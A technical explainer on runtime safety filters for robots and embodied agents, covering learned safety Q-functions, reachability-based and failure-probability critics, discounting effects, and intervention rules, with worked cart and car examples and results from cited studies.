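# Runtime safety filters for robots and embodied agents: learned safety Q-functions and constrained decoding

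## What a runtime safety filter is

A runtime safety filter checks each action that a robot is about to take and then passes, changes or replaces it. The filter sits between the motors and the robot's policy, which turns observations into actions. In robots with a planner that writes out steps in words, the filter sits between the planner and the software that executes the steps. The policy that proposes actions to perform the task is called the nominal policy, and it can be a neural network, a hand-written controller or a person.

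*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the primary controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works when a learned policy is in control instead of a person.

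### One control cycle

A robot acts in a loop. In each cycle, software uses the latest sensor observation to estimate the state, meaning where the robot and the things around it are and how fast they are moving. The nominal policy then proposes an action, and the filter checks whether that action is safe in the estimated state. The filter sends the action to the motors unchanged if it passes and replaces it if it fails.

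The filter has to do all of this in the time between two commands. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter works only if it meets the control deadline, uses a fresh estimate of the state, and has a feasible alternative to offer. The deadline is easy to meet for simple vehicles. The filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) takes 12.6 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. Large robot models are slow by comparison, so the filter often runs at a higher rate than the policy. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that produces actions 15 times a second and a safety layer that updates 60 times a second, so the layer can check each action against several fresh readings of the state.

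In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide every such filter into a monitor, a fallback and an intervention rule. The monitor scores the proposed action. The fallback is an action or policy whose only purpose is to keep the robot safe, such as braking or lifting the arm. The intervention rule determines what reaches the motors, given the score and the fallback. A driving filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) has all three. Its monitor computes how much room would be left if the vehicle started braking now, and its fallback is to brake. When that room is below a threshold, its rule blends the policy's command with the braking command in a fixed ratio.

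Hsu and colleagues give two conditions that the parts of a filter must meet. The monitor may pass an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe indefinitely afterward. The intervention rule must never allow an action that fails this check when the fallback's action would pass it. If both conditions hold and the robot starts in a state from which the fallback works, then every executed action leads to another such state, whatever the nominal policy proposes. The filter might never use the fallback, but it must always be able to.

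### Why checking the next state is not enough

A simple monitor that rejects an action only if it predicts a collision one control cycle later can approve actions when a crash is already unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). Suppose the car is 20 metres from a wall and the control cycle is a tenth of a second. If the car keeps its speed, it will be 18 metres from the wall at the next check, so the monitor approves the action. But even if the car brakes fully from the start of the cycle, it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

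The states of the system fall into three regions. The failure set contains the states that count as harm, here contact with the wall. Irrecoverable states are not yet failures, but they lead to failure whatever the robot does. The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) divides the states this way and illustrates the irrecoverable ones with a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb. A filter has to keep the robot inside the safe set, because avoiding the failure set one step at a time can still let the robot enter an irrecoverable state.

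The edge of the safe set depends on speed, brakes and steering as much as on distance. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute it for a model car on a race track and plot it at several speeds. At higher speeds, the edge is farther from the track boundary because the car needs more room to stop or turn.

A filter can also work with only part of the safe set, provided that the robot is able to stay in that part. Such a part is easy to find, but keeping the robot in it is often useless. For example, a robot that stands still in a room where nothing else moves will never collide with anything, but Hsu and colleagues point out that some customers would reject it. The larger the region a filter treats as safe, the more freedom the nominal policy has. The ideal filter overrides an action only if it would immediately take the robot out of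 the full safe set.

When other people are present, whether a robot can avoid a collision also depends on what they do. A designer can require safety against every behaviour within some bound, or accept a small probability of failure under a statistical model. Worst-case assumptions about pedestrians tend to cause the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot finds no motion safe enough and stops. The statistical approach fails when somebody does something that has low probability under the model. Any guarantee from a filter holds only under the assumptions used to derive it.

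### State values and Q-functions

The first step in making these regions checkable by a computer is to define a failure function h that is positive for states outside the failure set and negative for states inside it. The usual choice is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. For the car, h is the distance to the wall, and as the example showed, h alone is a poor monitor.

The state-value function V looks ahead. It gives the best outcome that any sequence of actions can achieve from a state x, where the outcome is the worst moment on the way:

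V(x) = max over action sequences u₀, u₁, u₂, … of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of h(xₜ) ], with x₀ = x

A state x is in the safe set exactly when V(x) is zero or more, which means some sequence of actions keeps the robot out of the failure set forever. For the car, the best sequence is full braking, and V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With a stopping distance of 25 metres, V is −5 at 20 metres from the wall and +1 at 26 metres.

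A Q-function applies the same measure to an action. Q(x, u) is the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it takes action u first and then acts as safely as possible. If the car brakes now, at 26 metres, it stops one metre short of the wall, so Q(x, brake) = 1. If it holds its speed for one cycle, it will be 24 metres away and need 25 to stop, so Q(x, hold speed) = −1. A filter with this Q-function therefore rejects holding speed while the wall is still 26 metres away. The highest Q over all actions equals V, and the action that attains it is a natural fallback, so one function can supply both the monitor and the fallback.

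Q is practical because the filter doesn't need a model of the robot's dynamics at run time. It computes a number directly from the current state and the proposed action, whereas a filter with only V needs the model to predict the state that the action leads to. The dynamics are reflected in Q through training, which uses recorded or simulated examples of what happened after each action. This suits machines whose physics is hard to describe accurately. Sue and colleagues tested their Q-based filter on a soft robotic limb, and Wang and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods to which Q-functions belong, when the system is available only as a black box.

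The term Q-function comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where it means the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Some safety critics (learned functions that score actions for safety) keep that form with a reward for staying safe, while others estimate the probability of a later failure. The right threshold depends on which of these the score represents. The car's Q-function above is exact, but neural critics of either kind are only approximations, and Hsu and colleagues warn that filters built on them come with no guarantees.

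### What the filter has to work on

The form of a policy's actions limits what a filter can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two positions for the filter. It can act before the agent chooses, by giving the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent chooses, by correcting the choice if it is unsafe. Only the first amounts to masking, and it requires actions that a program can list.

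Some vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot movements, divide the range of each movement dimension into a fixed number of intervals, such as 256, and represent each interval as a token. The model computes a probability for every token before it picks one. In constrained decoding, a filter sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before that choice. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), language-model developers use constrained decoding mainly to guarantee valid syntax. A robot's movement is harder to constrain this way than a data format, because each token sets only one dimension of the movement and the danger may depend on all of them together.

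Many controllers output a continuous vector instead, such as seven joint velocities, so there is no list of actions from which the filter can remove unsafe ones. The filter can correct the vector, typically by moving it to the nearest one that passes, or it can sample several candidates from the policy and keep one that scores well. Sampling several helps only if the policy's output varies between samples.

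Newer VLAs often propose an action chunk, a short sequence of continuous actions. A diffusion or flow model produces the chunk by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The VLA π0 uses a flow model, and the generalist robot policy Octo uses a diffusion model. Here too, a filter must sample or correct. It can draw several chunks from different noise and compare them, steer the refinement, or correct each action as the robot executes it. Chunks are harder to check than single actions because the robot will execute the later actions in states it has not yet observed. A Q-function for single actions can reliably score the first action, but it needs predicted states to score the rest in advance. Otherwise, the filter has to wait and check each action just before the robot executes it.

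When a planner outputs steps in words, such as "put the pan on the stove", the filter's options depend on how the planner produces them. If the planner chooses from a fixed menu of skills, the filter can mask the unsafe ones. If it writes freely, the filter can only check the finished step and then request another or rewrite it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a rewrite, in which the filter amends an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

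### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers had safety filters long before neural networks controlled robots. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. It switches to the simple controller when the system's state nears the limit of what that controller can handle. Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one branch of run time assurance, the aerospace term for safety filtering in general.

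The value function V comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which has its roots in Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs recast the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader as a question of how close the two will come. Similarly, V measures how close a robot will come to crashing. The classical method computes V on a grid over all states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. A seven-joint arm has fourteen, counting positions and velocities, which is the main reason for learning V instead.

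Control barrier functions instead limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe region. The robot may approach quickly from far away, but the allowed speed falls to zero at the edge. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one that respects this limit. The corrections are therefore smooth, whereas switching to a fallback can make the robot jerk back and forth. However, somebody has to find a valid barrier function first, and there is no general method for doing so. The region it protects is also often smaller than the full safe set.

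Shielding came from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They then solve a game between the agent and its environment in advance, and the solution determines which actions the shield forbids. This requires a coarse, finite model of the environment. The review by Hsu and colleagues unified reachability, barrier functions and several related methods in one theory, in which they all share a monitor, an intervention rule and a fallback.

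### Why training for safety does not replace the filter

Tölle and colleagues argue that training a policy only on safe demonstrations does not generally remove the need for a filter, though it may for simple pick-and-place tasks. Imitating safe examples gives no formal guarantee of safety in new situations, and some useful examples are too dangerous to collect, such as a person or an animal entering the workspace of a heavy arm.

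In the researchers' own experiment, fine-tuning π0 on 300 expert demonstrations of pick-and-place tasks did not make it safe. The arm frequently hit the table in the easiest task, and in the two harder ones it often knocked over obstacles while still completing the job. When they added a safety layer to the same policy, the trajectories were safe in all three tasks. However, the layer relied on knowledge of the robot's geometry and on boxes that the researchers drew around the obstacles themselves. The result supports using a separate check where good constraints are available, but it does not show how a robot would obtain them.

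Filters can also simplify maintenance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a developer who replaces the nominal policy does not have to verify the filter again, because the filter's guarantee does not depend on how the policy works. This is very useful for models that change every few months. They add that developers still need some confidence in the policy itself. A policy that keeps steering the robot towards the edge of the safe set will trigger repeated overrides, and the robot may stay safe without making progress on its task.

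### Safety, success and intervention

Three rates measure how a filtered robot performs. The safety rate is the share of episodes (single attempts at a task) without a violation. The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, safely or not. The intervention rate is the share of decisions in which the filter changes or replaces the proposed action.

Each of these measures is misleading on its own. The motionless robot has a perfect safety rate, and π0 without its safety layer had respectable success rates while knocking things over. Tölle and colleagues therefore also report how many successful runs were safe. This figure is easily confused with the safety rate, which also counts failed runs. The measures can also improve together. In the easiest task, the safety layer raised the success rate because an arm that does not hit the table can line up its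 grasp better.

The intervention rate needs the most care to interpret, because a low value can mean either that the policy rarely does anything dangerous or that the monitor misses what it does. Papers also count different things as interventions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* reports 3.3 fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps for its decentralised filter, about one every thirty seconds, and 7.4 for a centralised version that is equally safe and moves as much traffic. These figures count full switches to the backup manoeuvre. A barrier-function filter also makes small corrections without switching, so it can alter a much larger share of decisions. The same study varied how early the filter intervenes. There were no collisions at any setting, but the most cautious one reduced throughput from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second, which the safety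 rate does not measure.

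## How a safety Q-function is trained

The braking car's Q-function came from a formula, because a car's stopping distance is easy to calculate. Most robots have no such formula, so a neural network has to learn the scores from experience, recorded as transitions. Each transition contains a state x, the action u the robot took there, the next state x′, and a label for how safe the robot was.

The action that makes a crash unavoidable may come many steps before the crash, so a single transition rarely contains both. Training therefore has to pass the effect of a crash back to earlier actions. For each transition, the training program computes a target from the label and the network's current score for the next state, then moves the network's score for (x, u) slightly towards that target. A crash first changes the score of the last action before it. In later rounds, that score enters the target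 for the previous action, and so on back to the action that made the crash unavoidable. Ordinary Q-learning works the same way, but safety critics use different targets. One family learns the probability of a failure, and the other learns the worst margin the robot will reach.

In a small example that works for both, a cart is 3 metres from a wall and rolls towards it at 2 metres per second. At the start of each one-second step, the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 metre per second, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The failure function h is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 metres. An episode ends when the cart reaches the wall, where h is −0.5.

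If the cart brakes, it will be 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, and braking again will stop it there. If it holds its speed, it will be 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, and it will hit the wall a second later even if it brakes.

### Learning the probability of failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, or SQRL. They argued that engineers often cannot specify in advance which states and actions are risky, but can easily recognise a failure once it has happened, because the robot has fallen over or the hand has dropped the object. Their critic needs only that yes-or-no label. It estimates the probability of a later failure, so in this family a high score means danger. The target is

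target = 1 if x is a failure, and otherwise γ · Q(x′, u′)

Here u′ is an action the policy would take in the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between Q(x, u) and the target. A delayed copy of the network computes Q(x′, u′) so the target does not shift with every training update.

With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, every action taken 1 metre from the wall at 2 metres per second scores 0.7, because it leads to a collision on the next step. Holding speed at 3 metres leads to that state, so it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Braking at 3 metres scores 0 if the policy brakes again afterwards. The default threshold is 0.1, so a filter using this critic rejects holding speed and accepts braking.

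The discount makes it hard to read the score as a probability. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL* that with γ = 1 the score would be the probability of ever failing. With γ = 0.7, a certain failure k steps ahead scores 0.7 to the power k, which is 0.118 at six steps and 0.082 at seven. A threshold of 0.1 therefore allows an action that is certain to cause a failure seven steps later. A 14% chance of failing at the next step also scores about 0.1. The critic is in effect a short-range warning that protects a robot only if it can still save itself within about six steps.

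Srinivasan and colleagues trained the robot in two phases. In the first, the policy and the critic learn together while the robot practises an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. The program picks actions with risk scores just below the threshold, because these give the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. In the second phase, the robot learns a harder task while the critic blocks actions that score above the threshold.

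The SQRL experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round, while random noise disturbed its movements. It fell into the lava in 1% of cases while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 metres per second. It fell about 5% of the time, and a robot that learned without the critic fell about three times as often. The third task was to rotate a cube with a five-fingered hand. SQRL dropped the cube least often of the methods tested, but a policy without a critic became better at rotating it.

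The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. In the first task, the agent took the long way around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that a policy filtered in this way keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the training data cover every state and action the robot will meet, and that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. The cart violates the last assumption, because at 1 metre and 2 metres per second every action ends at the wall. Their experiments did not rely on these assumptions, and the proof gives little assurance about robots that can enter irrecoverable states.

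In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues used the same critic but trained it on recorded violations before the robot began to learn its task. They also trained a second policy, the recovery policy, solely to lower the critic's score. It takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose score is above the threshold.

If the task policy trains on the executed action, it never learns that its own proposal triggered a recovery, and it may keep proposing the same action. The program therefore stores each transition twice, once with the proposed action to train the task policy and once with the executed action to train the critic. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

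The experiments covered six simulated tasks and a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to use camera images to guide the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. The researchers divided the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding one to each. On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the physical robot, where the researchers ran each method three times. The simulated comparisons included SQRL, which started from the same pre-trained critic, so Recovery RL's gain over SQRL came from how it used the critic's scores.

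The ratio favours caution, though. A method with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1. Thananjeyan and colleagues also report successes and violations separately, and in most tasks Recovery RL completed about as many attempts as the best alternative or more.

### Learning the worst margin

A year before SQRL, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed the other family. They wanted to learn reachability values instead of computing them on a grid. Their critic learns the worst value of h that the robot will reach, so a high score means safety again. Without a discount, the score has to satisfy

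Q(x, u) = min{ h(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst later margin. The later margin is calculated using the maximum over actions in the next state, because the robot will choose its safest action there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but a safety Q-function uses the minimum safety margin along a path because safe moments cannot make up for a crash. Suppose one path has margins of 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −0.5, where the negative margin is a crash, and another has a margin of 1 at all four steps. The sums are 7 and 4, so a critic that adds up margins scores the path with the crash higher. The minimums are −0.5 and 1, so a critic that uses the minimum scores the safe path higher.

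Methods in this family learn more from each transition than they could from a yes-or-no label, since a near miss lowers the score even if nothing breaks. However, someone has to supply h. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) cite this as a drawback of the method of Fisac and colleagues, which needs a distance to the unsafe states, whereas their own critic needs only a signal when a failure occurs. Such a distance is easy to define for a wall but much less obvious for a spilled drink.

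The worst-margin score also needs no threshold tuning, because zero by definition separates safe actions from those that make failure unavoidable. The threshold for a failure-probability critic has to be tuned. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), whose own method is based on reachability, compared both kinds of critic on a double integrator, a system like the cart in which the controller sets the acceleration. SQRL's learning rule captured most of the safe states correctly, but how well it separated them from the rest depended heavily on the threshold.

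The undiscounted equation is unsuitable for learning because wrong scores can satisfy it as well as the true ones. Suppose training begins with a score of −0.5 for every action in every state. For any state outside the failure set, the equation then gives min{h(x), −0.5}, which is −0.5 again. A cart parked 2 metres from the wall is safe, with a true score of 1.5, but its score would stay at −0.5 however long training continued.

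Fisac and colleagues solved this with a discount. The target became

target = (1 − γ) · h(x) + γ · min{ h(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The first term mixes a little of the present margin into every update. With γ = 0.9, the parked cart's score moves from −0.5 to 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.30, and further updates bring it toward 1.5. Each full round of updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the scores converge to the same values wherever they start. An update with this property is called a contraction. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the discount is used because the undiscounted equation does not give a contraction. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states the contraction result for Q-functions. The result applies to exact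 updates, which a neural network only approximates.

The training program stores transitions in a buffer, draws a random batch, computes the targets and reduces the squared error. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use this same target for robot arms. An arm has infinitely many possible actions, so no program can search them all for the maximum. Instead, they train a second network, the actor, to propose the action with the highest score, and use that action's score in place of the maximum.

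### What the discount does to the scores

The discount affects both what the critic learns and how fast it learns. We can see this in the cart example by working backwards from the wall with γ = 0.9.

1. The wall itself has the value −0.5.
2. At 1 metre and 2 metres per second, h is 0.5 and every action leads to the wall. The score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.40.
3. At 3 metres, h is 2.5. Holding speed leads to the state in step 2, so it scores 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × (−0.40) = −0.11.
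4. Braking leads to a state from which the cart can stop at 2 metres, where h is 1.5. That state scores 1.5, so braking scores 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.60.

Both scores are higher than the true ones, but a threshold of zero still separates them. With γ = 0.8, that threshold no longer works. Step 2 gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.30, and holding speed then scores 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × (−0.30) = +0.26. A filter with its threshold at zero would allow holding speed, which makes a crash unavoidable. It would even allow speeding up, which takes the cart into the wall within the same second.

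| Action at 3 m and 2 m/s | No discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | +1.50 | +1.60 | +1.70 |
| Hold speed | −0.50 | −0.11 | +0.26 |
| Speed up | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With γ = 0.8, the episode has a 20% chance of stopping at once, when the worst margin so far is 2.5, and a 16% chance of stopping one step later, with a worst margin of 0.5. In the remaining 64% of cases, the cart hits the wall, with a worst margin of −0.5. The weighted average of these margins is 0.26. The critic's value is positive, even though the cart can no longer avoid the wall, because the episode might end before the crash.

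Discounting can raise a score but never lower it, because the target mixes h(x) with a number that is never larger than h(x). An exact discounted critic with its threshold at zero therefore never rejects a safe action, but it may accept one that makes failure unavoidable, which is the worse error for a safety filter.

A safety margin ε corrects for this. In the example with γ = 0.8, any ε above 0.26 and up to 1.70, such as 0.5, rejects holding speed and still allows braking. However, the right margin depends on the situation. If the same cart is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, it can still stop by braking now, and holding speed for one second again makes the crash unavoidable. But h is now 5.5 and the crash is one step further away, so with γ = 0.8 holding speed scores +1.31, and a margin of 0.5 allows it.

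Raising ε to 1.5 would catch both cases. But a score can never exceed h(x), so the filter would then reject every action when the cart is less than 2 metres from the wall, even if it is stationary. A higher discount factor works better here. With γ = 0.99, holding speed at 6 metres scores −0.40, close to the true −0.5.

A high discount factor γ makes learning slower and less stable. At the guaranteed rate, halving the largest error takes 7 rounds of updates with γ = 0.9 and 69 with γ = 0.99. When Thananjeyan and colleagues raised γ too far in a failure-probability critic, high risk scores spread over so much of the map that they hardly distinguished safe states from unsafe ones. They settled on values between 0.5 and 0.85, depending on the task. Sue and colleagues point out that discounting also causes problems for critics that add up rewards, because a fixed penalty for failure shrinks with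 every step.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, conclude that a Q-function trained with the discounted equation does not meet their definition of a safety filter, which requires that a robot restricted to approved actions never fails. In theory, the problem disappears as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update designed to keep the zero boundary where the undiscounted theory puts it. Its numerical results closely match conventional reachability solutions. If this holds for large neural critics, ε would no longer have to compensate for the discount, but it would still have to cover the network's errors.

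### Actions the robot has rarely tried

All the scores for the cart so far were exact solutions of their equations, but a trained network makes mistakes. The most dangerous ones are in its scores for actions that rarely appear in its data. It extrapolates these scores from other actions, and nothing in the data corrects them if they are too favourable.

The maximum in the worst-margin target makes this worse because it selects the next action with the highest score, even if that score is high by mistake. Suppose the cart has never sped up when it was 1 metre from the wall, and the network wrongly scores this action at +0.4. The maximum selects that score, so with γ = 0.9, the target for holding speed at 3 metres becomes 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.61 instead of −0.11. The error about an untried action has made an earlier, common action look safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues guard against such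 errors by training two copies of the critic and using the more pessimistic score.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues built a stronger remedy into the training itself. Their conservative safety critic learns the probability of failure, as in SQRL, but its loss has an extra term:

loss = ½ · (Q(x, u) − target)² + α · (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the policy's actions)

Reducing this loss lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data and raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose. The two averages roughly cancel when the policy's actions are similar to those in the data, so the estimated risk rises mainly when the policy favours actions the robot has seldom taken. The weight α sets the strength of this effect. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, with the sign reversed because a high value here means high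 risk.

During training, the robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes one whose failure probability, as estimated by the critic, is below a threshold. The threshold falls as the robot's recent failure rate rises. If that rate exceeds the permitted rate, the threshold becomes negative, so no action can pass and the robot takes the least risky action in the sample.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks: steering a point agent around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot. The robots failed up to 50% less often during training than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and they learned their tasks about as well or better. The main comparison did not include SQRL, which appeared at the same time, so it does not show how much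 the extra term adds to a plain failure-probability critic with a filter.

Two weaknesses remain. First, quite a few failures occurred even when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero, mainly because the critic was still inaccurate early in training. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the specified limits. Second, according to *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, the extra term makes the critic cautious on average, not for every action. That is a weak assurance for a filter, which judges one action at a time.

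### Where the failures come from

A critic needs examples of failures to learn about them, and a competent robot produces few. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the large number of samples needed to learn reachability values as a limitation, especially when a robot has a limited number of attempts. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a robot that starts with only a failure signal has to fail a few times.

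Researchers therefore cause failures on purpose. For its navigation tasks, Recovery RL placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task that required pulling one block out from among others, it guided the gripper to the blocks and added noise to its movements, which made it likely to knock something over. Even then, only 363 of 20,000 recorded transitions (less than 2%) contained a violation. On the surgical robot, 649 of 6,000 did (about 11%).

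This staged data mattered more than later experience. In the block task, performance dropped sharply when Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the training on recorded violations, and much less when they stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. The robot still did well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, and performance fell clearly only below that. But these tasks have only one or two kinds of failure, and the staged violations closely resembled the ones the robot would risk. A household robot can fail in far more ways than anyone can stage.

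Li and colleagues use the trained critic to find informative examples. They search for actions that the critic approves even though the current state already breaks a constraint or the next state would have no approved action. They then train the critic further on these counterexamples. The search needs a model of the system, and their four test systems were small, with three to six input variables.

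Training only on recorded data is attractive for recent large robot models because it puts no hardware at risk, but it removes the usual way of correcting the critic's overestimates. A robot that keeps collecting data eventually tries an action that the critic overrates, and training on the result lowers the score. A fixed dataset contains no such result, so overestimates that the network extrapolates from the data go uncorrected. Tabbara and colleagues finish training their critic before deployment, but they use data from simulated attempts in which the robot could act and fail. They add a positive ε at run time to allow for the remaining errors.

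### Which policy acts afterwards

Every score depends on what the robot is assumed to do after the action. In the cart example, braking at 3 metres scores 0 under SQRL's target if the policy then brakes again. If the policy instead holds the cart's new speed of 1 metre per second, the cart reaches the wall two seconds later, and braking scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would then reject braking, the only safe action, because the policy would not brake again.

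Srinivasan and colleagues found that a critic trained on all the data from early learning becomes too pessimistic, because policies at that stage act almost at random and even cautious actions end badly. Their solution was to train the critic on the filtered policy, which is the one that will be in control, but they applied the filter only when collecting the critic's data. The next action u′ in the target came from the unfiltered policy, because the critic rejected so many good actions early in training that learning stalled if the filter applied there too.

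Recovery RL trains the critic on the combination of task policy and recovery policy, which matches what the robot does at run time. The worst-margin target instead assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible from the next state on, which is true only if the fallback policy is that good. If an engineer trains a critic with this target and then installs a simpler fallback, such as a fixed braking routine, the critic will rate actions as safe even when only a better policy could recover from them.

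To see how often the fallback was at fault, Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In the block task, where a violation meant knocking over a block, the share was 95% for a recovery policy that learned directly from the critic and 98% for one that planned with a learned dynamics model. Some of these violations may have happened because the critic's warning came too late, but they are still counted as failures of the recovery policy. On the surgical robot, which worked from camera images, the share was zero, so every violation happened while the critic still rated the task policy's actions as safe.

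## How the filter turns a score into a decision

The intervention rule, which turns the critic's scores into an executed action, can matter as much as the critic. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules using the same critic. A robot arm completed its task safely in 38% of trials with one rule and 80% with the other.

### Pass the action or switch to the safest one

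The simplest rule executes the proposed action u_nom if it scores above the threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest score:

u = u_nom if Q(x, u_nom) > ε, and otherwise the u with the highest Q(x, u)

Researchers call this least-restrictive filtering because it leaves the nominal policy alone until the last moment when the robot can still avoid failure. It also takes little compute, since the filter needs only one score per cycle as long as the proposed actions pass. Sue and colleagues built their filter on this rule and proved that it is safe if the critic is perfect.

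Their critic adds up discounted rewards, so the researchers had to choose rewards that stop many safe steps from outweighing a crash:

- Each step outside the failure set earns up to 1 point, for example the distance to the failure set divided by the largest possible distance.
- The step that enters the failure set costs 1 / (γᵗ · (1 − γ)) points, where t is the number of steps since the episode began.
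- Each step inside the failure set costs 1 point.

Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty for a distant crash. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the penalty is 100 points. If the robot is in an irrecoverable state and will crash in 100 steps, the penalty counts for only 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6 points now, while the steps before the crash can earn up to 63.4. The state can therefore score +26.8 even though the robot is certain to crash.

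The penalty in the list above grows as fast as discounting shrinks it. A crash at step 100 has a penalty of 100 / 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 273 points, which is worth exactly 100 when discounted to the start of the episode. Even an endless run of perfect steps earns no more than 100 points, so a crash always outweighs the steps before it. In the example, the score is now at most 63.4 − 100 = −36.6. Irrecoverable states get negative scores and safe states get positive ones, so zero is the natural threshold. But the penalty becomes enormous in long episodes, reaching about 2.3 million points at step 1,000. The researchers therefore limit the length of training episodes, and a crash that would come after the limit carries no penalty.

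The proof assumes the exact optimal Q-function and a threshold of zero. In a safe state, at least one action has a positive score. The filter executes the proposed action if its score is positive and the highest-scoring action otherwise, so the executed action always has a positive score. Any action that leads out of the safe set has a negative score, because a crash follows and its penalty outweighs any reward the robot can collect before it. The filter therefore never executes such an action in a safe state, so the next state is also safe.

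The published version mistakenly states that the step out of the safe set earns a negative reward. By its own definition, the reward is positive if the next state is irrecoverable but not yet a failure. The theorem still holds because the later penalty is large enough, provided the crash comes within the episode limit.

The proof does not cover a learned Q-function, so Sue and colleagues raise ε above zero in practice. They tested this on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that drives forward and can only steer. The car had to reach a goal in one corner of a square without entering a forbidden disc in the middle. The unfiltered policy had an average return of 46.4 but was safe in only 1.7% of episodes. With the filter and a threshold of 67.4, found by searching over settings, the car was safe in 100% of episodes and the average return fell to 7.1.

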